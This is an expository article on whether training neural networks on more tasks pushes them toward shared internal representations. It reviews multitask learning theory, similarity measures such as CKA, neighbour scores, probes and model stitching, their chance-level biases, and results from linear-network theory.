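# Does training on more tasks push neural networks toward a common representation?

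## What the hypothesis says

The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why neural networks that learn separately, sometimes from different data, often develop similar internal activity. It holds that few internal arrangements are good enough for many tasks at once, so networks that learn many tasks have less room to differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as one of three causes of the similarity. The paper's wider conjecture is that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title alludes to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world only by the shadows on the wall, which correspond to a network's training data.

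### Networks, representations and tasks

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, with many adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training means feeding in examples, measuring how far the output is from the required one, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The designer chooses the inputs and the required outputs, but what the layers in between compute is learned in training.

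A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the activity that the input produces in that layer. This activity is a list of numbers, or vector, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Similar inputs tend to lie close together in that space. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model, where the vector for "dog" is near those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses". Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because unit 7 in one doesn't correspond to unit 7 in the other. Instead, they usually check whether the same inputs lie close together in both.

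A task is a mapping from inputs to required outputs, with its own training signal. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained a small network to steer along a simulated road while learning eight other tasks. Those tasks were to report things a driver might also notice, such as where the road's edges lie, whether it has one lane or two, and how bright the surface is. The input was a single strip of 32 pixels, and all nine outputs, one per task, were computed from the same 16 units.

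On new images, this network's steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best network trained only to steer, although both had learned from the same images. Performance also improved on five of the eight side tasks and hardly changed on the other three. When Caruana shuffled the side-task answers among the images so that they no longer matched, the advantage disappeared. So the gain came from the information in the related answers, not just from having extra outputs.

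### The hypothesis and its two companions

Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a representation must be competent for, the fewer such representations exist. As models come to solve more tasks at once, they write, "we should expect fewer possible solutions".

The argument is that each task constrains which representations a network can use. Let S₁ be the set of representations good enough for task 1, S₂ the set good enough for task 2, and so on. A representation that serves all N tasks must lie in the intersection S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N. Adding a task can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. For example, a neural network that only has to count a road's lanes can discard the road's position. If it also has to steer, any representation that discards the position is no longer good enough.

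This much is set theory and hard to dispute, provided the longer list of tasks contains the shorter one. (Three hard tasks may well leave fewer possible representations than ten trivial ones.) For convergence, the new task must also rule out some representations, and a near-duplicate of an old task rules out almost none. The representations that remain must also resemble each other. A set can shrink from a thousand representations to ten that are still as different from each other as any in the original thousand.

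The companion Capacity Hypothesis is that bigger networks are more likely to converge, because the larger set of functions they can compute is more likely to include the best representation, if there is one. The Simplicity Bias Hypothesis is that deep networks tend toward simple fits to the data, and bigger networks do so more strongly, which leaves fewer solutions that training will find. Huh and colleagues need something like the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis because they accept that networks can agree on all the training data and still differ internally. The effects of more tasks, larger size and simplicity bias are hard to separate in practice, because bigger models have usually been trained on more data and more tasks too.

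### Where the idea came from

The people who first trained networks on several tasks wanted better performance from limited data and were not concerned with whether two networks resembled each other. Caruana (1994), in *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation*, started from Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that networks should generalise better if they learn to represent the underlying regularities of a domain, and used related tasks to push them to do so. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, argued that a learner has to get its representation from many similar tasks rather than one.

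The fuller theory is in Baxter (2000), *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. It defines a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs. The learner draws its tasks from an "environment" of related ones, such as telling each letter of the alphabet from all the others, and uses one set of features for all of them. Baxter proved that the number of examples needed for each task grows as O(a + b/n), where n is the number of tasks, a reflects how many examples a task needs when the right features are already known, and b measures how rich the choice of features is. If a = 100 and b = 10,000, then, ignoring constants, a single task needs 10,100 examples, but with a hundred tasks each needs only 200. Features that work on enough tasks will also, with high probability, work on new tasks from the same environment. However, the theorem assumes that the tasks share features and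 bounds only the error, so two learners could both meet the bound with quite different features.

An experiment in Caruana's 1997 paper comes closer to the modern hypothesis. Networks start from random weights, so two training runs rarely end with the same weights. Caruana built two artificial tasks, one with good solutions A and B and the other with good solutions A and C. Networks trained on a single task reached its two solutions equally often, but networks trained on both tasks usually settled on A, the only one that worked well for both.

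A less well-known follow-up found the opposite effect. Caruana altered the A-or-B task so that networks always reached B. Networks trained on the other task alone were still equally likely to reach A or C, but in joint training they now usually reached C for that task, which the two tasks did *not* share. Adding a second task can therefore make a network less likely to learn a shared solution for the first.

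Huh and colleagues point to a more recent precursor, the contravariance principle of the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins. It holds that a harder task has a smaller set of solutions, so any two systems that solve it are more likely to be alike. Cao and Yamins proposed it to explain why artificial networks come to resemble parts of the brain. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) restate the principle for networks of a fixed size, saying that solutions to a hard task lie closer together than solutions to an easy one. They grant that the original was an informal philosophical idea, with no mathematical definition of difficulty or of the size of a solution set.

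Contravariance is about difficulty, and adding tasks is only one way to increase it. For example, naming a thousand kinds of object in cluttered photographs counts as one task, but it probably excludes more representations than twenty separate tasks about circles and squares on a plain background.

### Three claims that can come apart

The claim that training on many tasks leads to "a common representation" can mean any of three things. The first is *convergence between networks*, where separately trained networks come to have similar representations. The second is *sharing within a network*, where one network uses the same features or units for several of its tasks. The third is *recovery of the latent variables*, where the representation contains, in readable form, the variables that generated the data. In the driving example, these variables are the settings of the road simulator. The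 standard check for recovery is a linear probe, a linear map fitted to read a chosen variable out of the representation.

A simplified road network shows that these are separate. The simulator varies only the position of the road's centre, c, and its width, w. The two tasks are to report the left edge, c − w/2, and the right edge, c + w/2.

Suppose two separately trained networks both end up with one unit that holds the left edge and feeds only the left-edge output, and a second unit that holds the right edge and feeds only the right-edge output. Convergence is complete because the networks are identical. There is no sharing between the tasks, since no unit contributes to both outputs. Recovery still holds, because the centre is the average of the two units' values and the width is their difference.

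Suppose a network has one unit for a road's centre, c, and one for its width, w. Each output needs both units, so the tasks share the whole representation. A second network works like a lookup table, with a separate unit for each cell, or small range of centre and width. Both outputs read from the whole table, so the tasks again share the whole representation, and a probe can read c and w to within the size of a cell. But the two representations differ, because two roads lie farther apart in the first network the more they differ, while any two roads from different cells are equally far apart in the table.

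Recovery fails if one of the variables isn't needed for any of the tasks. Suppose both tasks depend only on width, w, such as whether the road has two lanes and whether a lorry can get through. Two networks might each keep a single unit for w and use it for both outputs. They would match each other perfectly, but no probe could find the centre in either.

Real networks will often fall between these extremes, and sharing in particular comes in degrees. Caruana trained one network with 64 hidden units on 120 small rules over six variables, each of the form "if A is above one half, output B, otherwise output C". The more variables two rules had in common, the more they relied on the same hidden units. Rules with no variables in common tended slightly to use different ones. The network received no information about which rules were related.

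The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis is about convergence rather than sharing, the subject of Caruana and Baxter's older work. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis involves both convergence and something close to recovery. Huh and colleagues borrow the name "Anna Karenina scenario" for the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way, and their own hypothesis adds that this common representation reflects a statistical model of the underlying reality. The addition matters because, as Quanta Magazine points out, strong models trained on the same data might become similar just because they all get better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told the magazine that half the field finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four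 authors, thinks they are wrong and that the differences between models are more revealing.

### What counts as a task

Caruana's road network had nine tasks because Caruana gave it nine outputs. Even in such simple settings, the number of tasks can depend on how the problem is described. Baxter notes that recognising a group of faces is normally treated as one problem with many labels, but it can equally be treated as a set of separate problems, one per face.

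How to count tasks is much more ambiguous for modern training methods. Huh and colleagues treat each of masked reconstruction, next-word prediction (the basic training of language models) and contrastive learning as many tasks at once. In masked reconstruction, for example, the network fills in hidden parts of an image, and each choice of what to hide is a separate task.

Contrastive learning has the most exact justification. The network receives two similar inputs, such as neighbouring sentences, and an unrelated third one. Training pushes the representation of the first input closer to that of its partner than to that of the stranger. There are no labels anywhere. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that partners come from the same hidden class (dogs, say) and that the stranger comes from a class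 picked at random. Telling partner from stranger is then a noisy way of telling two classes apart, and putting the class averages in place of the two individual inputs can only lower the expected loss. For any representation this gives

L_class ≤ (L_contrast − τ) / (1 − τ),

where L_contrast is the contrastive loss, L_class is the average loss over tasks that separate two hidden classes, and τ is the chance that two randomly picked classes coincide. With 1,000 hidden classes there are 499,500 such pairs, so the number of tasks is one or half a million, depending on who counts. The guarantee covers only the average, too. A representation can satisfy it and still do badly on some pairs, whereas the intersection argument requires competence at every task in the count.

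It is even harder to say how many tasks next-word prediction involves. Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models* lists things a model must know to continue ordinary sentences, such as grammar, the capital of Denmark, the Spanish for "pretty", and the sum of 3, 8 and 4. Other tasks are odder, such as predicting that a comma comes next. Wei treats the overall loss as a weighted average over a huge number of such tasks, and observes that as models grow, some tasks improve smoothly, some suddenly and some not at all. This makes it hard to count tasks by looking at the training data, because a task the model never learns doesn't narrow the set of solutions.

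Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, also describe language-model training as a massive multitask problem whose tasks overlap and are hard to delineate. For example, a new programming language that looks like Python may take few examples to learn because Python is already common in the data. They therefore used artificial languages, where they could set exactly how often a task occurred. Correlating a task's frequency with how well models learned it gave misleading answers, and in one of their three settings the trend reversed. They were studying how much data a task needs, not representational similarity, but any comparison where other things rise along with the number of tasks is open to the same error. Tasks are easy to count only when the experimenter builds an artificial world, as when Park (2026), in *Convergent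 World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, defines each task as a function of hidden attributes such as a city's coordinates.

Huh and colleagues say their argument "only holds for intelligences that are optimized to perform well on many tasks". A system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and the most efficient representation for a narrow job may be a shortcut detached from reality. They do not say how many tasks are enough for the argument to hold.

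## How similarity between representations is measured

Researchers test whether networks converge by measuring how similar their representations are, and the result can depend on the measure. CKA, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score and model stitching compare two networks, so they provide evidence about convergence. A linear probe examines one network at a time and helps show whether it has recovered the latent variables. None of these methods measures sharing between tasks within a network. To measure that, researchers usually silence some units and see which tasks the network then performs worse on.

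### Kernels and CKA

Since the units of two networks don't correspond, similarity scores usually compare relations among the inputs instead. The kernel of a representation f is the table of inner products

K(i, j) = f(x_i) · f(x_j),

with one entry for each pair of inputs. (An inner product multiplies two vectors unit by unit and adds up the results.) An entry is large when two inputs produce strong activity in the same units. Two networks of any size have kernels of the same size, as long as they receive the same inputs, or paired ones such as a photograph and its caption.

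Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA, for comparing networks. The first step is to centre each representation by subtracting every unit's average over the inputs. If K and L are the two centred kernels, then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)² ),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two kernels. It is 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other.

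An equivalent form is easier to work out by hand. Let X and Y hold the centred activity of the two networks, with one row per input and one column per unit. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where XᵀY is the table of inner products between the units of one network and the units of the other, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

As an example, take five roads from the driving simulator, with centre and width measured relative to their averages.

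| Road | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Width | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

Network 1 has one unit for the centre and one for the width. Network 2 is the same, except that its width unit responds a tenth as strongly. Over the five roads, the inner product of the two centre units is 10 and that of the two width units is 1.4. Centre and width are uncorrelated, so ‖XᵀY‖² = 10² + 1.4² ≈ 102. The inner products of each unit with itself are 10 and 14 in network 1, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(10² + 14²) ≈ 17.2. In network 2 they are 10 and 0.14, so ‖YᵀY‖ ≈ 10. CKA is therefore 102 / 172, or 0.59, even though both networks hold the same information.

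The kernels show that the disagreement comes from how much weight each network gives to width. Roads A and E are equally wide but lie on opposite sides. In network 1, the matching widths and opposite sides cancel, so the kernel entry for the pair is 0. In network 2, where width has little effect, the entry is −3.96.

### The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score

The neighbour score uses only the closest inputs. For each input i, list the k inputs whose activity is nearest to it in the first network, N_X(i), and do the same in the second, N_Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

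m = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

where n is the number of inputs. For the five roads with k = 2, the lists are as follows.

| Road | Nearest two in network 1 | Nearest two in network 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E | B, C | 1 |
| B | C, D | A, C | 1 |
| C | B, D | B, D | 2 |
| D | B, C | C, E | 1 |
| E | A, D | C, D | 1 |

The lists share 6 neighbours out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.6.

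Huh and colleagues used this score with k = 10 to compare text models with image models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between a network's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the CKA result, so it matters how the two scores behave. The choice of score made less difference among 78 image models, because most of the scores they tried were highly correlated.

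### What each score ignores

CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, reflected or rescaled as a whole. Reordering the units doesn't change it either, since that is a special case of rotation and reflection. Other invertible linear maps can change it, such as stretching a single unit in the road example. The neighbour score changes only when the lists of neighbours change. Moving a distant cluster of inputs even further away therefore changes CKA but not the neighbour score, and the same is true of many other distortions of large distances.

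Whether a score should ignore invertible linear maps is debatable. One reason to ignore them is that the layer above starts by taking weighted sums, so network 2 could compensate by giving its width unit ten times the weight. However, Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score which ignores all such maps can't distinguish between representations with at least as many units as inputs, provided the activity vectors are linearly independent. With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, some invertible linear map will turn any such arrangement of the inputs into any other. They add that the stretching carries information, because activity in networks trained from different random starts tends to vary most in the same directions.

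Activity that the network never uses also affects both scores. For example, adding 1,000 units of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, although the useful part hasn't changed (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*). Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under a close relative of CKA, activity irrelevant to the task can make two networks that compute the same function look arbitrarily different. They prove an analogous result for CKA itself. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks solve a task in different ways.

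### Linear probes

To use a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, records its activity on inputs for which the chosen variable is known, fits the probe on some of those inputs and tests it on the rest. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found that classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. Low probe accuracy in an early layer is therefore normal.

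A probe's high accuracy can come from the probe rather than the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a check in which every word gets a random label, the same one wherever it occurs, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. On activity from the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy but also reached 71.2% on the random labels. The difference of 26 points, known as selectivity, measures what the representation contributes better than accuracy alone. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones, and that probes can extract significant information even from random features.

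A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the variable, either. In synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a probe could read out a property with high accuracy even when the task didn't require it. So a real network that needs only a road's width may well encode the road's centre too. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed probe as weak evidence that the variable is absent, because it may be present in a nonlinear form or at another layer.

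### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can work with another's representation. Bansal and colleagues take the lower layers of network A and the upper layers of network B, freeze both, and train only a simple joining layer s between them:

output = B_upper( s( A_lower(x) ) ).

The stitching penalty is the error of this hybrid minus B's own error. The joining layer must be simple, usually linear, because a more complex one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues replaced A with an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

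The joining layer can discard useless activity and undo any stretching. The two road networks therefore stitch together perfectly despite a CKA of 0.59, because s only has to multiply the width by ten. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in real image classifiers. When they joined networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, the penalty was at most 5 percentage points, although CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Stitching can also show that a better-trained network has better lower layers, because they can reduce B's error, whereas CKA can show only that the two networks differ.

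However, two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they represent different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to name colours and another to read greyscale handwritten digits. They then connected the lower layers of the colour network to the upper layers of the digit network, and trained the connecting layer so that plain patches of each colour would produce a different digit. The hybrid was right 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Lower layers from an object classifier also worked with upper layers from a birdsong classifier. Stitching worked even when random noise replaced the lower layers' activity, as long as the noise formed one cluster per class.

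Smith and colleagues think clustering explains most of this. If network A sorts its inputs into ten tight clusters, a linear layer can send each cluster to the region that network B associates with one of its ten classes, whatever the clusters represent. These tests differ from Bansal and colleagues' procedure because the joining layer is trained on a task that B was not trained on. But in a test closer to theirs, where colour and digit both predicted the label, a network that relied on colour could still be stitched into one that relied on shape.

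Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that late layers of one small image network could stand in for much earlier layers of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such false matches to the method's failure to account for what each network treats as equivalent. A failed stitch does not prove that the representations differ either, because training may have missed a joining layer that would have worked.

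### Why unrelated networks score above zero

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies width (the number of units in a layer) and depth (the number of layers) as two reasons why bigger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

The effect of width on CKA follows from its formula. Suppose two networks each have d units, and their activity is recorded on n inputs. Suppose also that every recorded value is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so the networks have nothing in common.

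Each entry of XᵀY is then a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. The sum is 0 on average, but its square is about n on average, just as a random walk of n steps typically ends about √n steps from its start. There are d² entries, so

‖XᵀY‖² ≈ d²n.

In XᵀX, the d entries on the diagonal are the inner products of each unit with itself. Each is about n, so together they contribute dn² to the sum of squares. The other entries, roughly d² of them, behave like those of XᵀY and contribute about d²n. So

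‖XᵀX‖² ≈ dn² + d²n = dn(n + d).

The same holds for ‖YᵀY‖², which makes the denominator of CKA about dn(n + d). Dividing gives

CKA ≈ d²n / (dn(n + d)) = d / (n + d).

With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations have a CKA score of about 0.5. With 4,000 units they score 0.8. Getting the score for 1,000 units down to 0.01 would take about 99,000 inputs. The scores are high because nearly all inputs in a wide random representation are at right angles to one another. Both kernels therefore have large values on the diagonal and comparatively small ones elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises the CKA score.

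Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula that also covers unequal widths and yields the same 0.5 here. They also found the problem in real data when they compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images made little or no difference to ordinary CKA. A debiased version, which leaves out each input's comparison with itself, correctly fell to zero. Some recent work, such as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), uses the debiased version as its main score for this reason.

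The bias also affects networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple Gaussian model, that measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed, even if the true value is, for example, 0.25.

The neighbour score's chance level is much lower and doesn't depend on width. If two representations are unrelated, each neighbour on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, so that is the expected score. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. In the road example it is 2/4, so the score of 0.6 was barely above chance. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed k becomes a finer test as inputs are added.

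Depth matters because researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they often score every pair of layers and report the highest result, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper limit on this inflation that rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the limit is only about 25% higher for the 48-layer networks. But deeper networks are usually wider too, so the two biases tend to occur together.

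### Correcting the scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by measuring the score a given pair of networks would get by chance. The procedure compares one layer from each network in five steps.

1. Compute the score on the correctly paired data. Suppose it is 0.62.
2. Shuffle the pairing. Leave the first network's activity alone and put the rows of the second network's activity in random order, so that a photograph now sits beside the caption of some other photograph. Each network keeps its width and its internal correlations, but the link between the two is gone.
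3. Compute the score again, and repeat with a fresh shuffle until there are 200 such scores. These form the null distribution, the range of scores to expect from chance alone.
4. Set the zero point. Sort the 200 scores together with the real one and take the value 95% of the way up, which is the 191st of the 201. Call this τ, and suppose it is 0.52.
5. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ. Here that gives 0.10 / 0.48, or about 0.21.

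Perfect similarity stays at 1. Unrelated representations get a score above zero at most 5% of the time.

If the reported figure is the best score over all pairs of layers, it needs to be compared with a null distribution of best scores. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same new order to every layer of the second network, scores all the layer pairs again, and keeps only the highest score. The 200 maxima replace the 200 scores in steps 3 to 5. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best is not a reliable substitute, because in simulations with unrelated networks the result still rose with depth.

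Calibrated CKA scores closely match debiased CKA scores. Shuffling works for any similarity score, including those for which nobody has derived a correction, and it doesn't assume that activity is Gaussian. However, it loses some sensitivity because it sets the zero point near the top of the null distribution rather than at its average, so a weak but real similarity can score zero.

### What shuffling cannot correct

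The guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable when the networks are unrelated. Inputs that come in groups, such as frames from one video or photographs of one street, don't meet this condition, so the shuffles have to preserve the groups, for example by reordering inputs only within each group.

Calibration also doesn't put different scores on a common scale. As Gröger and colleagues acknowledge, representational similarity has no ground truth, so a calibrated 0.3 on CKA and a calibrated 0.3 on the neighbour score needn't mean the same thing. The choice of score still matters because, in the text-image comparisons, CKA no longer rises with model size after calibration, but the neighbour score does.

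A harder problem is similarity that both networks inherit from their inputs. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will produce similar activity in the early layers of almost any network, trained or not. Shuffling destroys this resemblance too, so calibration does not remove it from the score. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a copy of it with further training. They then estimated how much of each kernel the similarity of the raw images could explain, and subtracted that part. The scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair now scored higher, as one would expect. The comparison used only 20 images,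 so width probably accounts for some of the 0.99.

Gröger and colleagues tested unrelated random networks on the same inputs, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. However, those inputs were Gaussian noise, which lacks the clusters found in real photographs. The subtraction that Cui and colleagues use also has no obvious equivalent when one network receives images and the other captions, because there is no single set of raw inputs to compare.

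Experiments that change only the number of tasks avoid much of this difficulty, because if width, depth and inputs stay the same, a rise in similarity can't come from a bigger network or different data. But training on more tasks may lead a network to spread its activity over more directions, which raises the chance level of CKA much as extra units would. These experiments therefore still need a shuffled baseline for each condition.

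## Theory: the argument from shrinking solution sets

For a fixed architecture (the layers, their widths and how they connect), the set of networks that solve every task to a required accuracy is the intersection of the sets that solve each task, so adding a task never enlarges it. Huh and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in their argument for the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis. They write that as data and tasks scale, the volume of suitable representations "must proportionately grow smaller", and they expect separately trained networks to become more alike as a result. Neither claim follows just from the fact that adding a task never enlarges the set.

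### What a new task can rule out

The solution sets nest only if the longer list of tasks contains the shorter one, the architecture is the same, and the required accuracy is the same. Comparisons of real models often fail to meet these conditions. A bigger network has more possible weight settings, and more of them may solve the tasks. A network of fixed size that takes on extra tasks may get slightly worse at its old ones, and the set of networks that meet this lower standard can be larger than the original set.

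Even when the solution sets nest, a new task may not rule out any representations. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) treats two inputs as equivalent if every task requires the same answer for both. By its criterion, a representation can support every task, given a flexible enough readout, if and only if it produces different activity for inputs that aren't equivalent.

Suppose one task is to say whether a road is at least 3 metres wide, and another is to say whether it is at least 6 metres wide. Together they sort roads into three classes. A third task, counting the "yes" answers to the first two, leaves the same three classes, so it rules out no further representations. A task that asks whether the road's centre is to the left of the car splits each class in two, so it rules out some.

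The criterion restricts only what information a representation may discard. It does not limit extra detail or constrain the distances between classes.

A network can also solve all its tasks without sharing anything between them. In a layer of 100 units, 50 can serve one task and 50 another, and the network still belongs to the intersection of the two solution sets. If each task has ten different 50-unit solutions, this construction alone gives a hundred different layers. The same construction works for any number of tasks if the layer is wide enough, so the intersection argument provides no evidence for sharing within a network.

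### Three linear tasks

A small linear network shows how much solutions can still differ. Its input x is three numbers: a road's centre c, width w and brightness b. The layer computes h = Wx, where W is a 3 × 3 table of weights. Each task is to report a weighted sum of the three inputs by taking a weighted sum of the entries of h.

If the only task is to report the left edge, c − w/2, then W must preserve that combination but can do anything with the other two dimensions of the input, including discard them. Adding the right edge, c + w/2, leaves one dimension free, since the two edges together determine c and w. Adding brightness as a third task leaves no dimension free, so W must be invertible. Any two suitable tables W and W′ then differ by an invertible linear map, because W′ = (W′W⁻¹)W. A fourth task adds no further constraint if it reports a weighted sum of these quantities, such as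 the centre, which is the average of the two edges.

The three tasks exclude only tables that lose a dimension some task needs, and those tables have zero volume among all 3 × 3 tables. A table filled with random numbers is invertible with probability 1, so it already supports all three tasks.

The representations that remain can look very different. Let one network use the identity, so that its units hold c, w and b, and let another use diag(1, 1, 100), which multiplies the brightness unit by 100. Both solve every task, because the readout can divide by 100. Suppose the three inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

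CKA = (1² + 1² + 100²) / (√3 · √(1 + 1 + 100⁴)) ≈ 10,002 / 17,321 ≈ 0.58.

If the first network multiplies its centre unit by 100 instead of using the identity, CKA falls to 0.0002. So whether the tasks have made the networks converge depends on whether the similarity score ignores invertible linear maps, as stitching does and CKA doesn't.

### Which solution training picks

A linear network can change its hidden representation without changing its output, because the layer above can undo any invertible linear change. If W₁ maps the input to the hidden layer and W₂ maps the hidden layer to the outputs, then (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁ for every invertible Q. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived the complete set of solutions for such two-layer networks. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy, they picked a solution whose hidden activity formed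 the shape of an elephant. Its kernel had plenty of structure, but the structure didn't reflect the hierarchy.

They then looked for pressures that would fix the kernel, and found that robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with the squared size of the hidden activity plus that of the output weights, and all solutions that minimise this sum have the same kernel. Solutions with the smallest total squared weights also share a kernel with each other, and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours these solutions. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't fix the kernel, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

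The formula that Braun and colleagues derive for the smallest-weight solution applies to the road tasks. With the same uncorrelated inputs, the kernel is a weighted sum of the products for centre, width and brightness. The table gives those weights for four lists of tasks, all of which allow the same set of representations.

| Tasks | Centre | Width | Brightness | CKA with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
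| Both edges, brightness | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the centre | 1.73 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.995 |
| The same, plus 100 copies of the centre task | 10.1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Both edges, brightness in units 100 times smaller | 1.41 | 0.71 | 100 | 0.55 |

So a redundant task can change which solution training favors even though it rules none out. Two networks with the same list of tasks would match exactly here, but because of the shared penalty on large weights rather than the number of tasks.

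Ziyin and Chuang (2025) sharpen this separation with a different proof in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. They study deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Because the updates have a finite size, training behaves roughly as if it also penalised large gradients. Almost all weight settings that minimise the ordinary loss give mismatched representations, as the Q argument implies, but those that also minimise the gradient penalty all give representations that match up to rotation and overall scale. The match holds for every pair of layers, even if the two networks differ in width and depth and receive differently mixed versions of the same inputs.

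Ziyin and Chuang state that their mechanism has nothing to do with multitasking. They also list ways to break it, and a short list is enough to show how delicate the result is:

- Adding weight decay breaks the match between networks that receive different versions of the inputs, which is also a theorem in the longer paper behind the proof, *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). Braun and colleagues' result survives because it compares networks with identical inputs.
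- Training with infinitely small steps removes the gradient penalty, so the final representation depends on the random starting weights.
- Applying different invertible maps to the two networks' required outputs breaks the match too. Ziyin and Chuang predict this but have not tested it. The brightness row of the table shows a similar effect under weight decay.

These results are for linear networks, but nonlinear ones have some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units (a ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero) to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its activity on 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. This proves that networks can assign the same labels and differ inside, but experiments are needed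 to show whether ordinary training produces such networks.

### Minimal systems that solve the same tasks

The set also narrows if we assume that a system stores nothing it doesn't need. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves such a result for agents that see only part of their surroundings and must rely on memory. Each task is a bet on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. An agent's regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

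Suppose an agent's memory is in the same state after two different histories. After one of them the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ, and after the other at most ½ − γ, so the right bets are opposite. The agent has to bet "yes" with the same probability q in both situations. Its chance of betting wrongly is 1 − q in one and q in the other, which averages to one half whatever q is. If a share p of the sampled cases are like this, then

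average regret ≥ (p/2) · 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For example, with γ = 0.25 and p = 0.1, regret can't fall below about 0.033. As regret approaches zero, the agent's memory has to separate every such pair of histories that the bets test.

Two agents with vanishing regret on the same bets therefore both keep certain distinctions. Nayebi adds two conditions under which each agent's memory state can be computed from the other's. First, each memory must be minimal, meaning that histories calling for the same confident bets always leave it in the same state. Second, the bets must have a positive chance of exposing every remaining distinction.

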